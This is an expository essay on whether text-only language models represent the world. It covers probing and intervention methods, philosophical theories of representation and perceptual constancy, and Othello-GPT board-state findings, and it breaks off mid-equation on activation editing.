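# Do text-only language models represent the world? Board, map, time and colour findings judged by the standard of perceptual constancy

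## Text-only models and how their internal states are read

A text-only model is a neural network whose training data, inputs and outputs are sequences of text or other symbols, with no images, sound or sensors. Researchers who examine the numbers inside such models have recovered facts about things other than text, such as the position on a game board, the year in which a historical figure died, and how alike two colours look. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran place names through Llama-2, a family of text-only models from Meta, and found that a weighted sum of numbers inside the network gives a fair estimate of each place's latitude.

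Researchers disagree about whether such a result shows that the network holds something like a map or a summary of how people use place names. Such a summary would match the map because people write about neighbouring cities in similar ways. Before settling this, researchers need to establish whether the latitude is in the network or in the tool that extracts it, and whether the network uses it.

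### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. In models trained on board games, each token is a single move. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the training task as next-token prediction, in which the network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that might follow, written $P(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$. After "To be or not to", a trained network gives "be" a high probability. Training adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, called weights, over an enormous number of examples so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Training never scores the network on latitude directly, so latitude can matter only through its effect on which token comes next.

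Each token enters the network as a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. Each layer of the network then computes a new list from the previous one, and a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other tokens. In a sentence about a student choosing a class, for example, the list for "it" can take on information from "class". The list that a layer computes for a token in its context is called an activation. In Llama-2, an activation has 4,096 numbers in the smallest version and 8,192 in the largest. Many place names span several tokens, and Gurnee and Tegmark used the activation of the last one.

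The training task alone does not settle what a language model represents. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude that a network contains only token statistics because it learned to predict tokens. This confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full account of what the system does. The objective does not show that the network contains a map either, so researchers have to examine its internal states to find out.

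### Probes

The usual way of looking is a probe, a small model that a researcher trains to predict a property from a network's activations while the network itself stays fixed. For latitude and longitude, one runs $n$ place names through the network and stacks their activations as the rows of a table $A$, with the true coordinates in a second table $Y$. A linear probe predicts by weighted sum, $\hat{Y} = AW$, and has nothing to learn except the weights $W$. Gurnee and Tegmark found theirs by ridge regression:

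$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2 = (A^TA + \lambda I)^{-1}A^TY$$

The term $\|Y - AW\|^2$ is the squared error of the predictions, and $\lambda\|W\|^2$ penalises large weights, with a strength $\lambda$ that the researcher tunes. Without the penalty, a probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in the names it was trained on.

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose an activation has only two entries and there are six towns, three for training the probe and three held back for testing it.

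| Town | Activation | True latitude | Prediction, λ = 0 | Prediction, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | 1, 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B (training) | 0, 1 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| C (training) | 1, 1 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| D (held back) | 0.4, 0.5 | 10 | 19 | 14 |
| E (held back) | 2, 0.5 | 30 | 35 | 30 |
| F (held back) | 0.2, 2 | 50 | 62 | 42 |

Without a penalty the formula gives the weights 10 and 30, which reproduce the training latitudes exactly. With $\lambda = 1$ it gives 10 and 20, which do worse on the training towns and better on the others. The usual score is

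$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y$ is the true value, $\hat{y}$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average of the true values. It compares the probe with a lazy guesser who always answers with the average. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the guesser, and a negative score is worse. For the held-back towns the average is 30 and the guesser's squared errors add up to 800. Those of the penalised probe add up to 80, so its $R^2$ is 0.9; the unpenalised probe, with 250, gets 0.69.

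A nonlinear probe has its own layer between the activation and the prediction. Gurnee and Tegmark used one with 256 units and the form $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x + b_1) + b_2$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a probe can detect properties that no weighted sum captures, such as whether two entries have the same sign. But its success is weaker evidence about the network when the probe can compute more by itself.

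### Available is not the same as used

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech, using 45 labels. They then built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo's training had nothing to do with these labels, so a probe could get them right only by memorising the word–label pairs. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the nonlinear probe could have reached most of its score by memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the real and control scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe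 and 4.5 for the nonlinear one. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

Control tasks work best for properties of words that recur. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) notes that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. Memorization by the probe is less of a concern for place names, because the probe is tested on names it wasn't trained on.

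*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues against weak probes. It treats probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and concludes that researchers should use the best probe they can get. It also argues that, under a mild assumption, a network's activations hold exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does, because computation cannot add information about its own input. This result seems sound, but for the question of maps it is better taken as a reason to keep probes simple. The word "Cairo" already fixes Cairo's latitude for anyone with an atlas, so the amount of information does not distinguish the activation from the spelling. The finding that needs explaining is that a weighted sum of the network's activations is enough to recover the latitude.

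Even a simple and selective probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe detects. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where some property had the same value in every example, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare probing to measuring the ripples after block letters are thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word the letters spelled, but nobody would say the pond represents that word.

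Researchers can address this with an intervention, an experiment in which they change activations directly and record how the output changes. They can erase part of an activation, which is called ablation, or copy part of an activation from one run into another, which is called activation patching. For example, a researcher might copy part of an activation from the run on "The capital of France is" into the run on "The capital of Germany is". If the answer switches from Berlin to Paris, the copied part carries information that the answer depends on.

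Probes and interventions can give very different results. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer networks on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the latest one still open. A probe could recover the depth of nesting, with a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task. Erasing the directions that the probe had found did not reduce accuracy. Blocking one attention link, from the closing bracket to its partner, cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, against about one point for a randomly chosen link. However, further tests showed that the depth and distance directions do help determine where attention goes, so an ablation that has no effect shows only that the network can manage without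 a state at one place, and the network may still use that state elsewhere.

The gap also appears in models of ordinary language. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could often recover the relation between a concept and its parent category from Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, but the directions the probes found only weakly controlled the words the model predicted. Two Llama models scored fairly well on both tests.

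### When an activation counts as a representation

In machine learning, "representation" is often just another word for an activation. Philosophers of cognitive science use it for something more demanding, a state whose content helps to explain why a system succeeds or fails. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns that idea into criteria that an experimenter can test. A pattern of activations, taken across all the inputs of a task, represents a property if it meets these conditions:

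- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the system draws on that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong for some input.

If a probe can predict a property from a model's activations on unseen inputs, the activations contain information about that property. Showing that the model uses this information requires an intervention. The intervention must reduce the information available to every plausible probe, because nobody knows how the later layers decode it. It must also leave the activations otherwise unchanged, which is difficult because the same numbers carry many properties at once. If the output then gets worse, the model was using the information.

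The capacity for error is harder to establish. Millière and Buckner (2026) give the example of a frog's neural state that is usually triggered by flies but occasionally by bees. If the state represents whatever triggers it, then it represents flies-or-bees and is never mistaken. Calling the response to a bee a mistake requires a standard for what the state is supposed to respond to, and most theories take that standard from a history of selection, by evolution or by learning. Given such a standard, an experimenter can test whether an error comes from misrepresentation. Suppose a network follows a singular subject with a plural verb. If a probe finds "plural" in the activation, and shifting the activation towards "singular" corrects the verb, the network probably misrepresented the subject's number.

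Some philosophers would drop the misrepresentation condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps the conditions on information and use but not this one, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for its own purposes. The condition matters for latitude because an activation could represent where a town is or how people write about it, and these two hypotheses can predict the same probe outputs but differ on which outputs are errors. If the world's texts consistently put a town too far north and the activation followed them, it would be wrong as a representation of the town's location but right as a representation of how people write about the town.

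Harding's criteria do not settle which of those hypotheses is correct, and she does not intend them to. She stipulates the system's task, sets aside how symbols come to be about the world, and notes that all the properties she discusses can count as linguistic. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal state that carries the content, from the content itself, which is what the state is about. Probes and interventions are good at finding vehicles. Williams and colleagues list, among the questions still to be investigated, whether the content of a language model's states concerns real entities or only the distribution of words.

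### What "world model" means, and which world

Much of the debate uses the term "world model", which has too many meanings. *From Tokens to States* (2026) defines it so that every language model of the usual kind has one, because the token sequence counts as the state of the "world" and adding a token counts as the action. This definition settles the question only by leaving out the world beyond the text. In *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), the core sense is the ability to predict an environment's next state from its current state and an action. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in *AI and World Models* (2026), asks for "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of a set of entities. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, require a record of objects, their states and the rules by which those states change, and note that developers also apply the term to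 video generators.

The most careful attempt to make the phrase testable comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. There is a world $W$, the living room; an observation process $\alpha$, the camera, which turns the room into input; and a network whose first part, $f_1$, turns the input into an internal state. The internal state contains a world model $M$, say the robot's position on a floor plan, if a simple function $g$ of that state gives the same answer as a simple description $\varphi$ of the room itself:

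$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

In the latitude case, $g$ is the linear probe and $\varphi$ looks up the coordinates. This alone would allow trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add conditions. The model is "learned" if no equally simple function extracts $M$ directly from the input, "emergent" if none extracts it from the output, and "causal" if $M$ predicts some varying aspect of what the network produces. It may also be "local", meaning valid only for some inputs, which they suspect is the most one can hope for in a general-purpose system. They do not require the ability to simulate the effects of actions.

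The findings on boards, maps, dates and colours bear on whether models represent the world in the modest sense of having an internal state that matches the state of some domain and using it. Planning and simulation are separate questions, and Gurnee and Tegmark say that their coordinates do not amount to a dynamic causal model of the world. Even in the modest sense, the internal state must match the right thing, and a distinction from the study of perception helps here.

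The proximal stimulus is what reaches a system directly. For a frog it is the light on the retina, and for a text-only model it is the token sequence.

The distal property belongs to the thing that gives rise to the stimulus, such as the size of a fly for the frog or the latitude of Cairo for the model.

Li and colleagues distinguish the input from the world it describes, and remark that work on probes does not always do so. The two vary together. Writing about northern cities may mention snow and heating more often, for example, so a latitude probe could succeed on an activation that tracks this vocabulary and does not represent latitude. The same problem arises in vision, because at any fixed distance a larger fly produces a larger image on the retina. Philosophers of perception try to separate the two by asking what happens to the internal state when the distance changes but the fly does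 not.

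## Perceptual constancy and what makes a state about the outside world

A toad's midbrain contains a cluster of neurons, called T5(2) cells, that fire when a worm crawls past. Their firing usually leads the toad to snap. The worm affects these neurons indirectly. It reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image sets off signals in the optic nerve. The firing could be about the worm, as we would naturally say, but it could equally be about the worm-shaped image on the retina. The distality problem is to explain why a state is about the distant thing rather than a nearer link in this chain.

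On the simplest causal theory, a state is about whatever reliably causes it, so T5(2) firing is about the worm, the light, the retinal image and the nerve signals. Garson (2019) points out in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* that nobody accepts this theory. More refined theories have the same problem, however. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that theories relying on information alone still pick out the wrong link in the causal chain.

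Many philosophers therefore add a history of selection. Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which a state is about whatever evolution, learning or training selected it to track. In Karen Neander's version, a perceptual state is about worms if some mechanism has the function of producing that state in response to worms. It has this function if natural selection favoured earlier mechanisms of the same kind partly because they responded to worms. This gives a standard for error, but it does not settle which link in the causal chain the state is about. Balthazar explains in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* that Neander accepts that when evolution selects a system for doing one thing by doing another, it selects the system for both. A toad's visual system responds to worms by responding to patterns of light, so it has both functions.

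Philosophers also disagree about which property of the worm the toad represents. The toad's T5(2) cells respond to a piece of cardboard if it is small, elongated and moving along its long axis, but not to food that lacks those features. Neander concludes that the state represents this combination of features, while others think it represents food, or worms. Garson calls this the vertical problem and distinguishes it from the distality problem, because all the candidates concern the same object. For a language model, the vertical problem is which property of Cairo a state tracks, such as its latitude or its climate, while the distality problem is whether the state tracks Cairo or sentences about Cairo.

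### One object, many images

Several philosophers have looked for a solution in what psychologists call perceptual constancy. A system has this capacity if it can stay in the same state for the same property of the outside world (the distal property) while the input it receives (the proximal stimulus) varies. For example, a tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it flies away from you, although its image on your retina shrinks.

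An object of height $h$ at distance $d$ fills an angle of the visual field given by

$$\theta = 2\arctan\frac{h}{2d}$$

Balthazar quotes an example from the philosopher Peter Schulte in which a toad sees an object 1 cm high. The object fills 2° of the visual field when it is far away and 32° when it is close. These angles correspond to distances of about 29 cm and 1.7 cm. The toad's visual system normally produces the same T5(2) response in both cases.

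Researchers did not always think that such animals respond to real size. Adams and Maher (2017), in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, quote Schulte's summary of the early work on frogs, in which scientists called certain retinal cells that respond to small, dark, moving spots "bug detectors". Later experiments showed that frogs usually ignore small spots on the retina caused by large, distant objects, but respond to large spots caused by small, nearby ones.

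This suggests a way to rule out the retinal image as what the state is about. When the T5(2) cells fire normally, the object's real size is the same each time, but its image is sometimes 2° high and sometimes 32°, so no single image is always present. If the state is about something present in all the normal cases, it could be about the object but not about any particular image.

Constancy is hard to achieve because the stimulus does not fix what caused it. An image of 2° could come from a 1 cm object at 29 cm or from a 10 cm object at 2.9 m. The same problem arises for the lightness of surfaces. The amount of light that reaches the eye from a surface is the product of its reflectance $R$, the proportion of light that it reflects, and the illumination $E$ that falls on it:

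$$L = R \times E$$

The eye receives only $L$, and one known quantity can't determine two unknown ones. A white sheet in dim light can send the eye exactly as much light as a grey sheet in bright light. A visual system can solve this problem only by relying on assumptions about what the world is usually like.

Balthazar works through a simple mechanism of this kind, which assumes that the illumination is even and that the brightest patch in view is white. Suppose two surfaces fill the field of view, a white one (A) with a reflectance of 1 and a mid-grey one (B) with a reflectance of 0.5.

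| Illumination on A and B | Light from A and B | Reflectances under the assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 6 and 3 | 1 and 0.5 | correct |
| 3 and 3 | 3 and 1.5 | 1 and 0.5 | correct |
| 3 and 9 | 3 and 4.5 | 0.67 and 1 | illusion |

When the light dims evenly, both amounts halve, but their ratio and the mechanism's output stay the same. Under uneven light, the grey surface becomes the brightest thing in view, so the mechanism classifies it as white. Real vision is more complicated, but *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, by Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, describes a prominent psychological theory of lightness that also treats the brightest patch as white and accounts for a wide range of human illusions.

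### Burge on perception and registration

The philosopher Tyler Burge makes the most ambitious claim for constancy. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he contrasts perception, which represents things beyond the body accurately or inaccurately, with the mere registration of information. On his view, human smell only registers information. It has the biological function of responding to chemicals at the nostrils, and calling its states representations would explain nothing that the chemistry and the function do not already explain.

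Burge locates the difference in constancies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* uses his words to define these as capacities to represent things as the same "despite radically different proximal stimulations". Automatic processes in the visual system favour likely causes of a stimulus over unlikely ones, and so separate properties of the object from features of the perceiver's momentary situation. Burge calls this separation objectification. When the actual cause is an unlikely one, the result is wrong, as with the unevenly lit surfaces. The perceiver doesn't need to know the principles behind these processes, just as the solar system follows Kepler's laws without representing them.

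Adams and Maher quote Burge as holding that constancies are "necessary as well as sufficient" for perceptual representation. But according to a 2010 review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he takes them to be "certainly sufficient" and only conjectures that they are necessary.

Unlike the teleosemanticists, Burge denies that accuracy reduces to biological function. A predator detector that goes off too often might still help an animal survive, for instance if the false alarms made the animal stronger and more agile. The detector would then misrepresent the animal's surroundings without any biological failure. Schulte (2015), in *Perceptual representations*, argues that Burge's insights fit better into a teleosemantic theory, and doubts that Burge's own position is coherent.

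The claim that constancy is necessary faces several counterexamples. Ganson and colleagues consider how people judge the distance of nearby things from the angles of their two eyes. This is a standard example of perception, and Burge treats it as one, pointing out that the judged distance stays the same whether one looks at a red circle or a blue square. Ganson and colleagues reply that this is not constancy as psychologists use the term. Lightness constancy requires the visual system to separate two quantities that are mixed together in the stimulus. But the angles of the eyes already determine the distance of the point where the eyes converge, so there is nothing to separate.

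If Burge counts any stability under changing input as constancy, the notion becomes too broad, because it then covers smell, taste and pain, which he does not want to count as perception of this kind. Someone can detect the juniper in a gin through slight dilutions, and a burning pain can keep its quality while the heat varies a little. The objection matters for language models too, because a state that stays the same through some changes of wording may show no more than the kind of stability in the gin example.

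The boundary is also disputed in animals. Salmon return to their home stream over long distances by smell. Burge denies that this is perception because, as far as anyone knows, the salmon's sense of smell doesn't determine the direction and distance of anything. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article objects that salmon pick out the chemical profile of their home stream from a complex and shifting mixture and treat it as a sign of a stable thing in the world. On this view, Burge has generalised too quickly from vision.

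### Why constancy may not be sufficient

Adams and Maher, drawing on the philosopher John Haugeland, dispute the other half of Burge's claim by comparing constancy with shivering. Shivering has the function of indicating that a mammal's core temperature has dropped, and it can malfunction when the temperature is normal, yet it is supposed to be a mere response. The possibility of malfunction therefore doesn't distinguish constancy from shivering. The remaining difference is that a constancy mechanism indicates something outside the body, and Adams and Maher see no reason why greater distance should turn a response into a representation.

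Burge relies on constancy because it resembles a distinction between appearance and reality. Adams and Maher answer that the image on the retina is as real as the table that causes it. The image could be an appearance only if it already represented the table in some way, and Burge agrees that it does not.

They also doubt that it matters whether the image varies. A sphere has the same outline from every side, and it would be strange if people represented the shapes of cubes but not of spheres. This objection seems weaker than the comparison with shivering. The same visual system handles spheres and cubes, and it keeps its capacity to cope with changing outlines even when an object's outline stays the same.

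Second, Adams and Maher argue that a system has accuracy conditions of its own only if it can respond to its own errors, even if it often fails to do so. A window that someone says should be shut cannot shut itself, whereas a person who tells himself to shut his mouth can change his own behaviour. Constancy mechanisms often get the sizes of objects wrong in a predictable way, because the size of the retinal image still has some influence, an effect called under-constancy. The mechanisms cannot correct this error, but a larger system might be able to. There is some evidence that adult vervet monkeys punish infants for false alarm calls and reward correct ones, and Adams and Maher suggest that the monkeys' visual experiences might then be subject to a standard of accuracy in the right way.

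If this is right, constancy alone does not make a state a representation. But if a state does represent something, constancy could still help to decide what it represents. That is enough for comparing latitude with patterns of words as things a state might represent, and it does not depend on Burge's claim that constancy is sufficient for representation.

### Many routes to one state

Garson sets out and defends a more general argument from Fred Dretske's 1986 paper *Misrepresentation*. Dretske begins with creatures that have only one way of detecting something, such as a bacterium whose internal magnet points to geomagnetic north. He concedes that in such cases there is no principled way to say that the creature's internal state is about north rather than about the nearer cause.

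Now suppose an animal can detect a rattlesnake in two ways. The snake produces an image on the animal's retina, $S_1$, and a sound at its ear, $S_2$, and either is enough to put the animal into an internal state $R$. The state can't be about the image alone or the sound alone, since the other produces it just as well. The snake is the common cause of the image and the sound.

Someone could still say that $R$ is about "$S_1$ or $S_2$". Dretske answers that some animals can learn new signs. If a rat learns that a certain smell ($S_3$) accompanies rattlesnakes, the smell comes to produce $R$ as well, and later perhaps $S_4$ does too. All these stimuli are signs of the same thing, a snake. The list of stimuli is finite at any moment, but no finite list describes what $R$ is about over the animal's life.

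A critic could say that $R$ is about one list of signs today and a longer list tomorrow. Garson thinks Dretske invited this reply by speaking as if $R$ had both a changing content and a fixed one. Garson's correction is that $R$ is never about a list, because natural selection gave the species a mechanism for producing $R$ in response to whatever signs learning recruits, not to a particular list. Slater, however, argues in *Causal Naturalizing Semantics* that the appeal to learning fails to show how such a state could misrepresent anything.

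Schulte's 2018 account starts from a problem with Neander's solution. Neander had proposed that the toad's perceptual state is about the worm rather than the retinal image, because the image carries information about the worm but not the reverse. Schulte imagines an insect that turns red when it eats potassium, and toads that evolved to catch red insects because they need potassium. By Neander's reasoning, the toad's state should be about potassium, since redness carries information about it. But Neander holds that perception represents surface properties, such as redness.

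Schulte keeps Neander's framework and adds three conditions. A constancy mechanism must produce the state. If several things qualify as the state's normal cause, its content is the most natural of them, meaning the least disjunctive. This rules out disjunctions such as "an image of 2° or of 3° or of 4°". If several equally natural causes remain, the content is the most immediate one, so the state represents redness rather than potassium.

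Garson objects to all three. Constancy is one way of mapping many inputs onto one state, and Schulte requires it for the same reason that Dretske requires any such mapping, so that reason does not support the narrower condition. Garson compares this to taking an argument that knowledge requires true belief and using it to show that knowledge requires justified true belief. The naturalness condition gives the right answer but looks ad hoc to Garson, whereas Dretske only observes that some animals can learn new signs. The choice between redness and potassium belongs to the vertical problem, since both are properties of the insect.

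Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replies that these criticisms fail. He also argues that Garson's alternative fails because of what he calls the empirical problem and the problem of changing response functions. Even as Garson presents it, Dretske's argument applies only to states for which an animal can learn new triggers, and a toad could represent worms without having that ability. The broader idea of many routes to one state has an advantage for text, however, because the routes need not belong to a single sense, or to any sense at all.

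### The surrogate in the stimulus

Balthazar raises two difficulties for any account based on constancy. One concerns evolutionary history. Suppose an animal has a mechanism that could cope with changing light, but all its ancestors lived under exactly the same illumination. Each surface colour then always produced the same light at the eye, so the history of selection gives no reason to say that the resulting state is about the colour rather than the light. For the state to be about the colour, the proximal stimulus must have varied while selection was at work, and an unused capacity to cope with such variation isn't enough.

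The other difficulty is more serious and appears in the table of the two surfaces. When the light dims evenly, the amount of light from surface A falls from 6 to 3, but A is still the brightest patch. Being the brightest patch is a property of the light at the eye, and the mechanism works by responding to it. This property is present whenever the mechanism correctly detects white, so it can stand in for the colour of the surface. Balthazar calls this use of a stand-in the proximal surrogate strategy and argues that more realistic models of colour vision use it too, with more complex properties of the stimulus.

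Schulte could say that white is a more natural property than being the brightest patch, because the latter is a relation between patches. Balthazar answers that the surface property that produces the colour is also a relation, since an electron absorbs a photon only if the photon's energy matches the gap between the electron's level and a vacant higher one. One could instead choose reflectance, the surface's disposition to reflect certain proportions of light. But this disposition has very different physical causes in different surfaces, including the energy levels of electrons and the size and shape of tiny structures, so reflectance may be no less disjunctive than the rival property.

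The philosopher Karl Bergman argues that teleosemantics can accept that some representations have indeterminate content, in roughly the way that some words are vague. The toad's state would then be about both worms and certain patterns of light, with no fact favouring either.

Balthazar's argument seems right about what constancy can achieve. Any system that works only from a stimulus must respond to some property of the stimulus, however complicated. Constancy can rule out simple candidates for what a state represents, such as the size of the retinal image or the amount of light from a patch, but it can't rule out every property of the stimulus.

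### From vision to text

Burge, Dretske and Schulte developed these theories for animals, and Burge and Schulte specifically for perception, so applying the standard to text-only models extends it beyond its intended cases. The structure of those cases still carries over: a property stays fixed while the signals that carry information about it vary, and an internal state tracks either the property or the signals.

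Burge holds that an accurate perception must have the perceived thing among its causes. A worm causes the light that the toad sees, but when someone types "Cairo", the city's latitude is not acting on the model. It influenced the training text long before, through surveyors, atlases and writers. Those people's beliefs about the latitude come between it and the model in the causal chain. Applied unchanged to text, Schulte's immediacy condition would therefore make the model's state about what people believe or write about Cairo. The real latitude and the reported one differ only where the texts share a mistake, as when they all put a town too far north.

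With these cautions, the standard yields four tests. Let $x$ be a text, $v(x)$ the value that the text gives to the distal property, such as a latitude, and $s(x)$ the part of the model's activation that is supposed to represent this value. The tests apply only to $s(x)$, because the whole activation also carries information about spelling, grammar and much else.

Invariance is the requirement that different texts with the same value produce the same state:

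$$v(x) = v(x') \;\Rightarrow\; s(x) \approx s(x')$$

The capital of Kazakhstan, for example, was called Tselinograd in the Soviet period, then Akmola, Astana, Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022, and Astana again. The names share few tokens, but the city has stayed at about 51° north. If a state tracks the city's latitude, it should have roughly the same value for every name. The match need not be perfect, since under-constancy is normal in animal vision. It is useful to compare how much the state varies across one city's names with how much it varies between cities.

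Discrimination is the complementary requirement, that similar texts with different values produce different states:

$$v(x) \neq v(x') \;\Rightarrow\; s(x) \neq s(x')$$

The phrases "the capital of Kazakhstan in 1995" and "the capital of Kazakhstan in 2005" differ only in the year, but they refer to places about eight degrees of latitude apart, because in 1997 Kazakhstan moved its capital from Almaty to the city later named Astana. A state that represents location should differ between the two phrases. Similarly, in vision, a small object nearby and a large one far away can produce images of the same size, and a toad with size constancy responds to them differently. Without this requirement to discriminate, invariance would be trivial, because a state that never changed would count as representing every property.

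A state passes the test of use if the model's later processing depends on it, which researchers check with interventions. In the toad, T5(2) firing leads to prey-catching, and on a teleosemantic account natural selection could favour the mechanism only because its states had effects of this kind. A state that a probe can read but that changes nothing in the model has no such effects. Some philosophers require more than use in this sense. Ganson and colleagues, following a later argument of Dretske's, distinguish a rat that learns to pursue white walls because they indicate treats from a bacterium that moves towards warmth by a fixed chemical reaction. The rat would stop if white walls ceased to indicate treats, while the bacterium would continue whatever its internal states indicated. An intervention can show that a model's output depends on a state without showing that this dependence would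 change if the state stopped indicating the same thing.

The last test, success against a rival target, addresses the problem of the surrogate in the stimulus. A rival target, $r(x)$, is a pattern in the text that correlates with the distal property and that the state might track instead. The researcher has to name one and find texts for which it and the distal property give different predictions. Suppose the suspected rival to latitude is talk of snow. Moshi is a Tanzanian town about three degrees south of the equator, at the foot of snow-capped Kilimanjaro. A state that tracks latitude should place Moshi near the equator, whereas one that tracks snow words should place it much too far away. One such town proves little, but many of them can show whether latitude or talk of snow predicts the state better.

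Such a test only counts against the rivals that someone has thought to try. It can never count against the function of the text that the network computes to produce the state, because that function predicts the state perfectly. Similarly, some property of the light must always accompany the output of a visual mechanism. It is more informative to compare the distal property with patterns that a researcher can describe without looking inside the network, such as which words occur near a name.

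Failure is also hard to interpret. In the uneven light, the visual mechanism follows the brightest patch and gets the colour wrong. Its state may have been about the brightest patch all along, or it may be about the colour, in which case this is an illusion. The same two readings would be possible if a model placed Moshi too far from the equator. The case that a state is about a rival, such as the brightest patch, is stronger if the state follows the rival wherever it diverges from the real colour or location, including in ordinary texts like those used in training. By Balthazar's argument about history, it also matters whether the training text ever presented the same value in varied ways. If a town appeared under only one name and in one stock phrase, nothing in the training would favour reading the state as about the town rather than the phrase.

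### Why invariance needs the other tests

Invariance is the closest of the four to what philosophers mean by constancy, but it isn't decisive, because even invariance and discrimination together leave at least two other candidates.

One possibility is that the state tracks the meaning of the words. A model might produce the same state for "Cairo" and for the city's name in Arabic because it has learned that the two are translations of each other. This abstraction from spelling would be an achievement, but the state might track only how the expressions function in language. Pairs such as the two Kazakhstan phrases help separate meaning from place, because "the capital of Kazakhstan" kept its meaning in 1997 while the place it picked out changed. However, a model could also learn from text which city goes with which year, so a correct answer does not rule out a purely linguistic explanation.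 For proper names, the distinction between meaning and place may partly disappear, because some philosophers hold that the meaning of a name is simply the thing it names.

The other candidate is the set of texts itself. For any value $v$ there is a set containing every text that fixes it:

$$C_v = \{x : v(x) = v\}$$

A state that appears for exactly these texts could be about the value or about membership of the set. Dretske and Schulte faced the same objection about retinal images. Schulte's naturalness condition would favour the value, because the texts may have nothing else in common. Dretske's argument would also favour it if the set were open-ended and the model could acquire new ways of reaching the same state. A researcher could test this by introducing an invented name for Cairo in the prompt and checking whether it then produces the same state as "Cairo". If it did, the state could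 not depend on a fixed list of expressions, though it could still depend on some other pattern in the text.

Board games are the clearest case of this difficulty. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and changing a single move can lead to a different one, so invariance and discrimination are easy to test. But the rules determine the position completely from the moves, so a game reaches a given position exactly when its moves belong to the set of sequences that lead there. No choice of games can therefore show that a state is about the position and not about that set, or the reverse. An experiment can still compare the position with simpler patterns in the moves and check which of them the model uses to choose its next move.

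## Board positions in models trained on Othello and chess moves

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. In the usual notation, letters name the columns and numbers name the rows from the top. White starts with discs on d4 and e5, and black with discs on e4 and d5. Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The enclosed discs then change colour. A player who has no such move must pass, and a game lasts at most 60 moves.

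The written record of an Othello game lists only the squares the players chose, such as "f5 d6 c3". When black plays f5, the white disc on e5 turns black because it lies between f5 and d5, but the record does not mention e5. The same disc may change colour several more times. Working out who owns e5 from the record requires tracking every move that changed it. A network trained to continue such records might do this, or it might rely on patterns such as "c3 often follows d6".

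### A network that predicts legal moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a text-only model, Othello-GPT, on game records. Each of the 60 playable squares is a token, and the input does not specify which squares are neighbours. The network has eight layers, and its activations have 512 numbers. One version learned from 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random, and another from about 110,000 human championship games.

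Li and colleagues checked whether the move to which their network assigned the highest probability was legal. The network trained on synthetic games was wrong in 0.01% of cases and the one trained on championship games in 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To test for memorisation, they trained another network on synthetic games but left out all those that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games that could not have been in its training data was still 0.02%.

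They then trained probes to predict from an activation whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives each probe's lowest error across all layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Training must have put the board position into a form that the nonlinear probe could decode. The probe's computing power alone does not explain its success, because the same kind of probe did little better than a linear one on the untrained network, which received the same moves.

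To find out whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues edited activations in the middle of the computation. They chose a square, for example one with a white disc, and decided that it should be black. Then they changed the activation $x$ in small steps,

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

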